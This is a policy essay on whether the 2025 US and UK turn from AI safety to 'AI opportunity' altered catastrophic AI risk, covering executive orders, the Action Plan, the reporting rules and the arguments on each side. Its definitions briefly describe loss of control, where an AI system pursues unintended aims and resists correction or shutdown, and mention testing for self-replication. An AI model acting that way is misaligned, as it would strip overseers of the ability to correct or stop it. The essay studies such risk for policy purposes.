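# Whether the 2025 turn to AI opportunity changed the trajectory of catastrophic AI risk

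## The 2025 turn from AI safety to AI opportunity

In 2025 the United States and, to a lesser degree, some of its allies changed the stated aim of their AI policy. Through 2023 and 2024 their leaders had given unusual prominence to the dangers of the most capable systems. From January 2025 they put economic growth, wide adoption and staying ahead of other countries first. People who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about the effect of this shift, called here the *opportunity turn*. Some hold that it made catastrophe more likely by removing oversight and speeding up a race. Others hold that it changed little, because the United States had no binding federal rules for the most capable models before the shift, and because company practices, state laws and government testing continued after it.

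The turn was a series of separate steps that several governments took over about a year, though both sides often speak of it as a single event. Only some of the steps had legal force, and a few of the documents that announced the new priorities also ordered work on AI safety.

### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023 but would not count as one now. Few companies can afford to train such models. The best-known of these *frontier developers* are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

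*Catastrophic AI risk* is the chance that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. One route is misuse, in which someone uses a model to help them do deliberate harm, such as growing a pathogen or finding software flaws that let them shut down a power grid. Another is an accident, in which a system fails, or its operators trust it with something it cannot handle, in a place where the failure can spread. A third is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. The term excludes harms such as bias, deepfakes, lost jobs and breaches of privacy, but the "AI safety" policies of 2023 and the policies that replaced them dealt with these as well as catastrophic risks.

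Lawmakers who want a rule to cover only frontier models usually set a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens in the training text (words or pieces of words). A model with one trillion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is just under the 10²⁶ at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report, and nine times the 10²⁵ above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Such a threshold is attractive because a developer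 knows the figure before anyone has tested the model, but it is a crude proxy for danger because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation.

In a *pre-deployment evaluation*, testers examine a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release, for instance by setting it hacking tasks or asking it questions about biological weapons. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs these evaluations for the government. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, so that testers can see what the model is able to do even where it would normally refuse. The developer decides whether a bad result delays the release, unless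 a law gives that power to someone else.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can watch for abuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies, and a user with some skill can remove the safeguards through further training. Researchers and small companies value open weights for much the same reason, since they can use and change the model without going through the developer.

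### Safety first, 2023 and 2024

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on October 30, 2023. Two days later the British government opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute at about the same time. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described the British institute as the first state-backed organisation to focus on advanced AI safety in the public interest, responsible for testing new kinds of AI and finding out what each new model could do.

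At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish *safety frameworks*, policies stating which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not make the testing public or cover every frontier developer. They were also voluntary, like the Seoul promises.

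"Safety first" describes the emphasis of those years, but governments were not holding AI back. In October 2024 Biden issued a memorandum pushing national security agencies to adopt AI faster, and on January 14, 2025, in his last week in office, he signed an order to speed up the building of data centres and their power supply.

### January to June 2025

The turn began in Britain on January 13, a week before Donald Trump took office, when the government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan. He set the government three goals, which were to invest in the foundations of AI (computing power, data, skilled people), to push adoption across the economy, and to make Britain "an AI maker, not an AI taker" by backing domestic companies. His recommendations included a twentyfold expansion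 of public research computing by 2030 and "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get power and planning permission more quickly. Clifford judged underinvesting to be much riskier than overinvesting.

The plan that launched Britain's opportunity policy came with a promise of more safety regulation than Britain then had. Clifford listed the safety institute among Britain's strengths and recommended that it grow. In the UK government's response to the plan (2025), published the same day, ministers agreed. They also said they intended to put the institute on a statutory footing, and promised to consult on a law to protect citizens from the "critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models.

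In Washington the break was sharper. Trump revoked EO 14110 on January 20, within hours of taking office. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, pointed out the next day that Biden's data-centre order was still standing, and put this down to Trump's wish to see the industry grow. (Trump replaced it in July, according to a note in the U.S. Code.)

Executive Order 14179 followed on January 23. It is short, under two pages in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it Trump declared it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and then gave his officials three jobs:

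- to write an action plan for that policy within 180 days;
- to review everything that agencies had done under EO 14110, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy, granting exemptions in the meantime where they could;
- to revise, within 60 days, two Biden-era memoranda on how federal agencies themselves buy and use AI.

The review was needed because revoking an order does not by itself undo what agencies have already done under it. In January, it was unclear what would survive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* described several possible outcomes, from keeping large parts of Biden's work to scrapping it without a replacement, and noted that Trump had not addressed the future of the US safety institute.

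Vice President JD Vance gave the turn its slogan in February 2025, when he told the third summit in the series, in Paris, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not about AI safety. The French hosts had named it the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign its closing statement. Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute became CAISI in June. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, presented growth and protection as parts of one policy. In a written statement to Parliament on February 24, he said that none of the prosperity the opportunities plan was meant to bring was possible "unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents" (Kyle, 2025).

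### The US AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race*, the plan Trump had asked for in January. It had invited public comments and received more than 10,000, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, a welcoming review from a free-market think tank. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025) counted more than 90 policy actions in the plan.

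The White House arranged these under three "pillars": accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Each pillar has short chapters that give a paragraph or two of reasoning and then a list of recommended actions, most of which name a lead agency. The plan assigned work to the executive branch but made no law, so its effect depended on whether the agencies carried out their assignments.

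Many of the assignments in AGORA's full text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) are plainly deregulatory. Agencies were to find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI development or deployment. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was to review investigations begun under Biden and drop theories of liability that burdened AI innovation. Agencies that fund AI were to consider how heavily a state regulated AI before funding projects there, although the White House also wrote that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, a change that has little bearing on catastrophic risk either way. Data centres were to get quicker environmental permits.

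Other chapters resembled Biden-era policy. The White House conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and wanted the Pentagon's research agency to lead a programme on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against attack. It warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and it assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for these risks together with their developers. It also called for a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI-related security threats, and for the government's standard cyber incident response plans to cover AI. It was stricter on biosecurity. Every institution with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic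 DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and this requirement would be enforced rather than left to voluntary assurances.

That last requirement fell on laboratories and universities. The risk-related items gave the government more ways to learn about dangers and respond to them, but none obliged a frontier developer to test a model, report on it or hold it back. Some items, such as tighter enforcement of chip export controls and the encouragement of open-weight models, do not fit neatly under either heading.

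### Separate acts by separate governments

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its "Digital Omnibus", which would delay parts of the AI Act. On December 11 Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order against state AI laws that he presented as a continuation of EO 14179. *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, a critical essay from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, treats the two as one retreat from regulation. They were legally quite different, as were the other acts of that year.

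| Date (2025) | Who acted | Act | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 13 | UK government | AI Opportunities Action Plan | Recommendations, most of which ministers accepted |
| January 20 | President Trump | Revocation of EO 14110 | Immediate |
| January 23 | President Trump | EO 14179 | Binding instructions to federal agencies |
| February 11 | US and UK governments | Refusal to sign the Paris statement | None; the statement bound nobody |
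| February and June | UK and US governments | New names for the safety institutes | Administrative |
| July 23 | White House | AI Action Plan | Recommendations to federal agencies |
| November 19 | European Commission | Digital Omnibus | A proposal, for Parliament and member states to decide |
| December 11 | President Trump | Order against state AI laws | Instructions to sue states and restrict funds; no power to repeal a state law |

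Whether the turn mattered is a separate question for each row, because one act may have made a catastrophe more likely while another made no difference or even helped. For the revocation, the answer depends on which duties were still in effect on January 20. For the renamed institutes, it depends on what the staff tested before and after the change, and for the Action Plan, on which of the 90-odd assignments the agencies carried out. For the European proposal, it depends mostly on dates.

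### The partial return of federal testing in 2026

US policy changed direction again in the spring of 2026. On May 5 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, and said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST described the agreements as an extension of earlier partnerships, renegotiated to fit the Action Plan. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may choose to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other outside partners.

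Observers disagreed about how large a change this was. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described it as a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. The Congressional Research Service saw more continuity, because the government still relied on voluntary evaluation and was still shifting its attention from AI safety, meaning how models themselves behave, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

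The details of the voluntary process are hard to judge from outside. On August 3, an official told CBS News that the rules were final but would not describe them (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Forlini (2026) reported a day later that the White House had no plans to publish the rules and would show them only to a select group of companies. They were still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, starting with which models the process covers. The article's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, though Trump's order expressly states that it does not authorize a mandatory one.

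## What the competing readings claim

Someone who says that the opportunity turn "changed the trajectory" of AI risk may mean that the world was more dangerous in the summer of 2025 than it would have been under Biden's policies, or that it will stay more dangerous for years. A person can believe either claim without the other, and the two need different evidence.

### Level, path and counterfactual

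The *hazard rate* is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Its value on one date is the level of risk, and its path over the coming years is the *trajectory*. The turn changed the trajectory if, from January 2025 on, the hazard rate follows a different path than it would have without the turn. A rise in the hazard rate is not enough to show this, because models became much more capable in 2025 and 2026, which may well have increased the danger under any president.

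The *counterfactual* is the path without the turn. Nobody can observe it, so its assumptions have to be stated. Here, EO 14110 stays in force, agencies keep writing rules under it, and the later acts of the turn do not happen. Markets and technology are the same, Congress does not pass a strict licensing law, and Chinese companies keep advancing. Comparing the actual record with an ideal regime instead would show a large effect, but most of it would come from never having had that regime, not from the turn.

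"The same" should mean that the worlds with and without the turn start from the same point in January 2025, with the same investors, scientific ideas and Chinese competitors, and then differ only because of policy. If it meant that technology develops identically in both, no policy could have sped it up, and one of the main charges against the turn would be false by definition.

Competition with China, commercial pressure and rising capability all helped cause the turn, and each could also have affected risk directly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1. On January 27 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that R1 showed how competitive the race would be, and that Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". If an American developer then cut its testing short, the reason might have been DeepSeek, Trump's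 policy or both. Google's decision in February to drop a promise not to build AI for weapons is similarly hard to attribute. The news site Context listed it among companies' responses to the policy shift, but a company that wanted military contracts had a motive regardless of the shift.

Talk of a race is also older than the turn. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri collects examples going back to 2022. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries, and Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI.

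By June 2026, when Trump signed EO 14409, the White House was "acting very differently", according to Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*. But a policy lapse of a year and a half can do lasting damage. A later government cannot recall the weights of a dangerous model published during the lapse, and experts who leave a testing body may not come back.

### A numerical illustration

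Let h(t) be the hazard rate at time t. The chance P of a catastrophe between now and time T is

P = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period. If the period is divided into very short steps, the chance of getting through each step without a catastrophe is 1 minus the hazard in that step. Multiplying these chances gives exp(−∫h dt), the chance of getting through the whole period without a catastrophe, and P is 1 minus that.

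The numbers below are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones.

| Path of the hazard rate over ten years | Total hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% a year | 0.100 | 9.5% |
| The same, but a fifth higher for the first 17 months | 0.103 | 9.8% |
| The same, but a twentieth higher for all ten years | 0.105 | 10.0% |
| Climbing steadily from zero to 2% a year | 0.100 | 9.5% |
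| The same climb, six months earlier | 0.110 | 10.4% |

A 20% rise in the hazard is a large effect for a policy change. But if it lasts only 17 months, roughly the time between the revocation of EO 14110 and the signing of EO 14409, it raises the ten-year chance of catastrophe by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A 5% rise that lasts the whole decade does more harm, and so does a climb in hazard that comes six months earlier. The 17-month lapse would have to raise the hazard by about 35% to match the first and about 70% to match the second. An early lapse matters even less if the hazard starts near zero and climbs, because there is little hazard to multiply. A 20% increase over the first 17 months then adds about 0.04 of a percentage point.

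The figure for earlier arrival depends partly on counting hazard over only ten years. If the hazard starts rising six months earlier, half a year of high hazard replaces half a year of low hazard within the decade. But if the danger eventually passes because researchers learn to control very capable systems, and that discovery also comes six months earlier, the total hazard over the long run does not change. Faster progress adds to the total only where defences, laws and safety research do not speed up with it. Anyone who argues that a race leaves "less time for safety" has to show that such a lag exists.

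### The argument that the turn raised risk

Critics of the turn seldom set out their whole case in one place. Assembled from what several of them have said, it runs:

1. Before the turn, federal oversight kept catastrophic risk lower than it would otherwise have been.
2. The turn removed that oversight.
3. Nothing equivalent replaced it.
4. The turn also sped up a race to build more capable models, which leaves less time to make them safe.
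5. Therefore the turn raised catastrophic risk.

Alondra Nelson, who had been acting director of the White House science office under Biden, told the Associated Press that the revocation of Biden's executive order was a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement" (*Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Until the day of the repeal, companies building the most powerful models had to give the government their safety test results and other information. The reporters added that little was publicly known about how these confidential exchanges had worked.

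In February 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who heads a research institute at the University of Cambridge, told the news outlet Context he was worried that the administration's push against regulation would encourage the leading American companies to stop developing safety frameworks. No federal rule required those frameworks, so his warning could come true even if EO 14110 had been weak. He also feared that, with fewer researchers working on AI safety, societies would rely on models that criminals and hostile states could attack or misuse.

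Other critics use strong language about dangers short of catastrophe. *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites sex trafficking on Instagram and users' unhealthy attachments to chatbots. A reader could accept its argument in full and still think the turn had no effect on catastrophic risk.

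Abiri offers the most developed case. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month of extra speed adds more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win first and fix problems later. He argues that this strategy is good only if three claims are true, and he rejects all of them: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys.

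Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index to dispute that a lead in AI would last. In Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened even though private investment in AI in 2024 was about $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Abiri argues that knowledge spreads too easily to hoard because costs fall, companies publish their models' weights, models leak, and researchers change jobs.

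Abiri's evidence that good rules need not slow anyone down comes mostly from other industries. For example, British financial firms that tested products in a regulator's "sandbox" were authorised 40% faster than usual. He grants that bad rules can be costly, and says the Dodd-Frank Act cost American banks more than $50 billion a year. One of his AI examples also weakens his argument. China's mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, by about six months, and he says himself that six months is a large part of any lead in AI.

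Abiri expects deregulation to worsen security over each period he considers. Within a year, it would help propagandists and hackers, because nobody would have to label synthetic media or answer for the damage. Within one to three years, it would weaken the checks that keep biological weapons out of reach, including the screening of synthetic DNA orders (which the White House's Action Plan proposed to tighten). In the longer term, it would push countries to deploy systems they cannot control or recall.

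If Abiri is right, the usual defence of the turn fails. But a policy can rest on bad reasoning and still have little effect, and the turn raised risk only if it removed something that was working or sped up the race.

Abiri's view of regulation is also hard to reconcile with the charge that the turn sped up a race. If well-designed rules don't slow developers down, removing them should not make development any faster. A critic could reply that EO 14110 was not that well designed, or that the speed came from elsewhere, such as faster permits for data centres. A critic could also use Abiri's own point that governments may act on rumours that a rival is close to a breakthrough. In that case, official talk of a race could lead other countries to speed up even if no American company did.

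The five-line argument needs another premise to be valid, that no other part of the turn did enough good to offset the harm. Without it, the turn could have removed useful oversight and hastened the race but still lowered risk overall. The argument also leaves out how long the rise in risk lasted. If the testing agreements and the voluntary process of 2026 are equivalent to the oversight that was removed, the loss of oversight was temporary, and any lasting rise in risk must come from the race or from damage that outlasted the gap in oversight.

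### The argument that it changed little

The sceptical case is easier to state:

1. When Trump took office, no binding federal rule stopped a frontier developer from training or releasing a dangerous model.
2. The things that did restrain developers (their own safety practices, state laws and government evaluations) continued.
3. Commercial incentives have far more influence than federal policy on how fast developers move and how careful they are.
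4. Therefore the hazard rate has followed nearly the same path as it would have without the turn.

Several people said something similar in the week of the revocation. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer that the order's "work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded". She meant the reports and recommendations Biden had asked agencies for, which anyone could still use. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, also thought that agencies had finished much of the work, and noted that the AI Safety Institute had its own legal foundation. Adam Thierer, who was glad to see the order go, wrote for the R Street Institute that he expected many of its policies to remain. All three were discussing how much of Biden's policy would survive, and none claimed that catastrophic risk was unaffected. The compulsory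 reporting by developers did not survive.

The law firm Jones Walker gave a fuller account of the substitutes in 2026. Its lawyers wrote that with federal safety regulation "on indefinite hold", state law was filling the vacuum, along with insurance, contracts and companies' voluntary commitments. This is good evidence that other restraints existed, but it doesn't establish whether they were as strong as the federal rules would have become. The word "vacuum" is also misleading, because little federal regulation had been lost.

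The argument from commercial incentives has an optimistic and a pessimistic version, and both imply that the turn mattered little. Ryan Carrier, the director of ForHumanity, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, gave the optimistic version to Context. He said that safety will help to sell products and that seriously harmful systems "cannot survive", whatever governments do, because users and the people affected will not put up with them. This could work for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, since people notice and go elsewhere. It is much less convincing for catastrophes, where the first serious harm may be the disaster itself and most of the victims may never have been customers. In the pessimistic version, companies will race for as long as there is money in it, and a mild federal rule will not stop them. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* expressed a similar doubt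 about 2026 policy, predicting that EO 14409 was unlikely to change what the industry does.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that there was no effect on risk because no binding rule stopped a release. A duty to report does not forbid anything, but a company may test more carefully if it knows officials will read its results, and those officials may spot a danger in time to prepare. The conclusion follows only if the reporting duties made little difference to anyone's behaviour.

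The actual record of December 2026 should be compared with what federal policy would have been by then had EO 14110 stayed in force. Sceptics tend instead to compare policy just before and just after January 20, 2025, and find that little disappeared. But the order was less than fifteen months old, and agencies might have built a good deal more on it by December 2026, or nothing more if the courts or Congress had stopped them.

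If some state legislators acted because the federal government had pulled back, their laws are partly a consequence of the turn. Risk might then have stayed about the same because state laws made up for the lost federal protection, rather than because the turn had no effect.

Finally, "little" should be defined with a number. Many people would call a lasting 5% relative increase in the hazard rate little, and it would be nearly impossible to detect. In the illustration, it added nearly half a percentage point to the probability of catastrophe over ten years. If the catastrophe killed 100 million people, that would mean more than 400,000 additional expected deaths.

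### The argument that it lowered risk

Defenders of the turn mostly talk about prosperity and national strength. A case that it also made catastrophe less likely would go:

1. A secure American lead protects against catastrophe, because a country that is well ahead can afford to be careful and can set the terms for others.
2. The turn made the American lead more secure.
3. Federal rules written this early would have been bad ones, and hard to get rid of.
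4. The turn prevented them.
5. Therefore the turn lowered catastrophic risk.

JD Vance made part of this argument in Paris, warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military purposes. Neil Chilson and Josh Smith of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, told the White House that if the United States stumbled or slowed, "China is poised to take the lead". In *Comment on Request for Information* (2025), they advised regulating particular uses of AI with a light touch, arguing that general-purpose models pose no inherent risk to consumers until someone applies them to a purpose. None of the three said that an American lead would make an engineered pandemic or a loss of control less likely.

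Abiri sets out the missing link in order to attack it. Under what he calls the "race-to-safe-first" thesis, democracies must be the first to build AI that matches human abilities, so that they can give it good values before authoritarian states entrench bad ones. He replies that being first does not keep anyone safe for long, because models leak and people can strip the safeguards from the copies. A hostile state that can get hold of someone else's system does not need to build its own.

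The complaint about early rules has more open supporters. Thierer wrote for the R Street Institute that Biden had gone "too far, too fast". He had earlier told Congress that Biden's executive order on AI turned the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law meant to encourage production, into a means of curtailing it. *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, a 2023 post in the technology newsletter Hardcore Software, went further, calling the order premature and a clear case of regulatory capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it covers. These objections concern the order's legality, timing and likely beneficiaries, and do not show that it would have made a catastrophe more likely.

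Dean Ball comes closest to showing that. Ball was the main staff writer of the Action Plan and left the White House after five months. Unlike many opponents of regulation, he expects AI to become extremely powerful, and told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years is above 80%. He thinks a model is unlikely to turn on humanity, but he takes misuse seriously and mocks the idea that the remedy for a man-made pandemic is to sue the terrorist. He worries about early rules because "regulation invites path dependency". He says people are still far from understanding the problem and may lock themselves into an arrangement that brings about the world they were trying to avoid. His example is that a law restricting open-source AI too soon could take away what might turn out to be a remedy for the excessive power of a few AI companies.

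Ball supports some rules, as his response to the events of June 2026 showed. On June 12 the government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In *Leviathan Waking*, published in Hyperdimensional, Ball described a country that had gone within weeks from implausibly lax to incomprehensibly strict, and called for Congress to pass a law binding both industry and government. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, an essay in Chilson's newsletter Out of Control, similarly called for a statute with clear standards. The episode complicates the argument that the turn prevented bad rules, because the turn may only have postponed them to a moment of alarm, when officials had less time to think and no published procedure to follow.

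The argument has two logical gaps. First, a country that is ahead can slow down and be careful, but it can also use its advantage to go faster, so the argument needs a premise about what American companies and officials will do with a lead. The size of the lead matters too, since a developer only a few months ahead may feel more pressure to cut corners than one with no hope of winning (researchers use formal models of racing to study when this happens). Second, a bad rule isn't necessarily a dangerous one. A clumsy reporting rule might waste a great deal of money and still reduce the hazard a little. The conclusion holds only if the rules that Trump prevented would have harmed safety itself, for instance by blocking better rules or keeping good defensive tools from the people who need them.

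### Where the arguments collide

Nelson saw EO 14110 as a safeguard and Sacks saw it as a handicap, but both assume that it had some force. If the order did little to constrain developers, revoking it cannot have removed much protection or freed American companies to pull ahead of China. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale, who was in Washington for Trump's inauguration. He called the order overly long but declined to say what was harmful about it, and said he strongly agreed with parts of it.

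The acts that make up the turn may also differ in their effects. Looser controls on chip exports could raise risk, for example, while stricter DNA screening lowers it. The formula multiplies each change in the hazard rate by how long it lasts, and increases and decreases can cancel out. An overall effect near zero could therefore mean that none of the acts mattered, or that several had large effects in opposite directions. In the second case, a government could still reduce risk by reversing the harmful acts and keeping the others.

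## What revoking the 2023 executive order removed

EO 14110 ran to more than 100 pages, and most of it concerned the government's own work. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, classifies the order as applying mainly to government. The critics' first two premises are that federal oversight was limiting catastrophic risk and that the 2025 turn removed that oversight. Both premises therefore rest largely on section 4.2, which set out what frontier developers had to tell the government.

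### The reporting duty

Biden's order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", and from anyone who owned or was building a very large computing cluster (thousands of chips networked together to train AI). Dual-use foundation models are large general-purpose models that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public health, or would be after slight modification.

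The Secretary could set the technical thresholds and revise them over time. Until then Biden's own applied, which the Federal Register (2023) gives as:

- 10²⁶ operations of training for a model in general;
- 10²³ operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA;
- a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster in a single data centre.

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because these models are much smaller than chatbots but may help more directly with designing a pathogen. A cluster at the limit, running at full capacity, would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs use well under full capacity, so a month is more realistic.

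Model developers had to report their current and planned training, who held their models' weights, and how they protected the training and weights from thieves and hackers. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what they had done about the problems. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include any results on four risks, which match the main routes to catastrophe quite closely: whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself and spread.

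Nothing in section 4.2 let the government block a release. A company could tell the department that its new model was alarmingly good at virology and publish the weights the next day. Before NIST's guidance existed, the duty also covered only tests "that the company has conducted", so a company that had not tested for biological risks had no results to send. (The blank might still have interested the officials who read the report.)

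### The survey and the proposed rule

Biden addressed section 4.2 to the Secretary of Commerce, so companies had no obligations under it until the department acted. The department relied for its legal authority on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from any person to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. An earlier order, EO 13603, had delegated this power to Commerce. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), better known for export controls, uses it to survey industries and had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

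On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. This was a one-off. In September it proposed to make reporting permanent, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The process would have worked as follows:

1. Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it was training a model above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to within six months. A notice due on April 15, for instance, would cover plans up to October 15.
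2. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to fix them. It would have seven days to answer any requests for clarification.
4. A company with nothing more to report would confirm this each quarter, and could stop after seven quarters in a row.

The questions had to cover the topics in section 4.2 of the order, but BIS could add others about safety, reliability or national security. BIS counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. This definition mattered more as developers put more computation into those later stages. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

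The penalties were those already in force for other industrial surveys. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it can subpoena a company that fails to answer and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. An official who wilfully discloses a company's confidential answers faces the same penalty. The fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, but its executives might take the prison term more seriously.

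BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering its questions would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about eight weeks of one employee's time each. Even at $500 an hour, the total would be $2.5 million a year. OpenAI alone was on course to spend roughly $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Agencies often underestimate such burdens, but even ten times the estimated cost would be trivial by comparison. The rule also had no waiting period to slow a release. It is hard to see how this part of the order could have "hamstrung" anyone, as Sacks put it, or how dropping it could have sped anyone up.

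In their comments, Anthropic and OpenAI asked for changes but did not object to compulsory reporting as such. Anthropic asked BIS to collect reports twice a year instead of quarterly, give companies longer to answer, adjust some definitions and keep the information secure. OpenAI wanted standardised questions about national security, and a promise that the government would use the answers only to ensure that safe and reliable AI was available.

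Bullock (2024), of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, thought the Commerce Department's proposed rule "might just be the most significant U.S. AI regulation to date". Bullock pointed out that voluntary commitments let companies decide what to share and when, whereas the rule would let the government choose the questions and enforce the answers. The claim is plausible, but a rule did not have to demand much to be the most significant so far. By Bullock's own description, this one asked developers for little more than "an e-mail or two" every few months.

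Bullock expected reporting to continue unless the next administration changed course, which it did. The proposed rule's comment period closed on October 11, 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump took office. The rule would have become section 702.7 of the bureau's regulations. In mid-2026, Counsel Stack's *15 CFR Part 702* and Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 702* still ended at section 702.6.

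The 2023 executive order required continuous reporting, but when the order was revoked, the only compulsory collection of information on the public record was a survey sent a year earlier. The regulation intended to make reporting continuous was still a draft.

### What ended and what survived

Trump revoked the order in EO 14148, which listed it as item (ggg) among many of Biden's executive actions. How far each piece of work under the order had progressed determined how the revocation affected it and what was left for the review Trump ordered three days later in section 5 of EO 14179.

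| Work under EO 14110 | Status on January 20, 2025 | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of frontier developers | Completed in 2024 | Answers already with the department, and ageing |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposed | Never took effect |
| Rules on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services | Unfinished | Presidential instruction ended |
| Steps to make AI safety guidelines compulsory for critical infrastructure | Unfinished | Presidential instruction ended |
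| NIST guides to generative AI and secure development | Published | Still available as voluntary guidance, subject to review |
| Memoranda on federal agencies' own use of AI | In force | Trump ordered a revision within 60 days |

The completed work fared best, as Givens and the Conference Board had predicted, but nearly all of it was advice that developers could already ignore before the revocation. Everything that might have become a binding rule for private companies was unfinished. For example, Biden had told his national security adviser and budget director to work with the agencies that oversee services such as power and water towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for those services' operators. Such rules would have addressed accidents in deployment, which the reporting duty barely covered.

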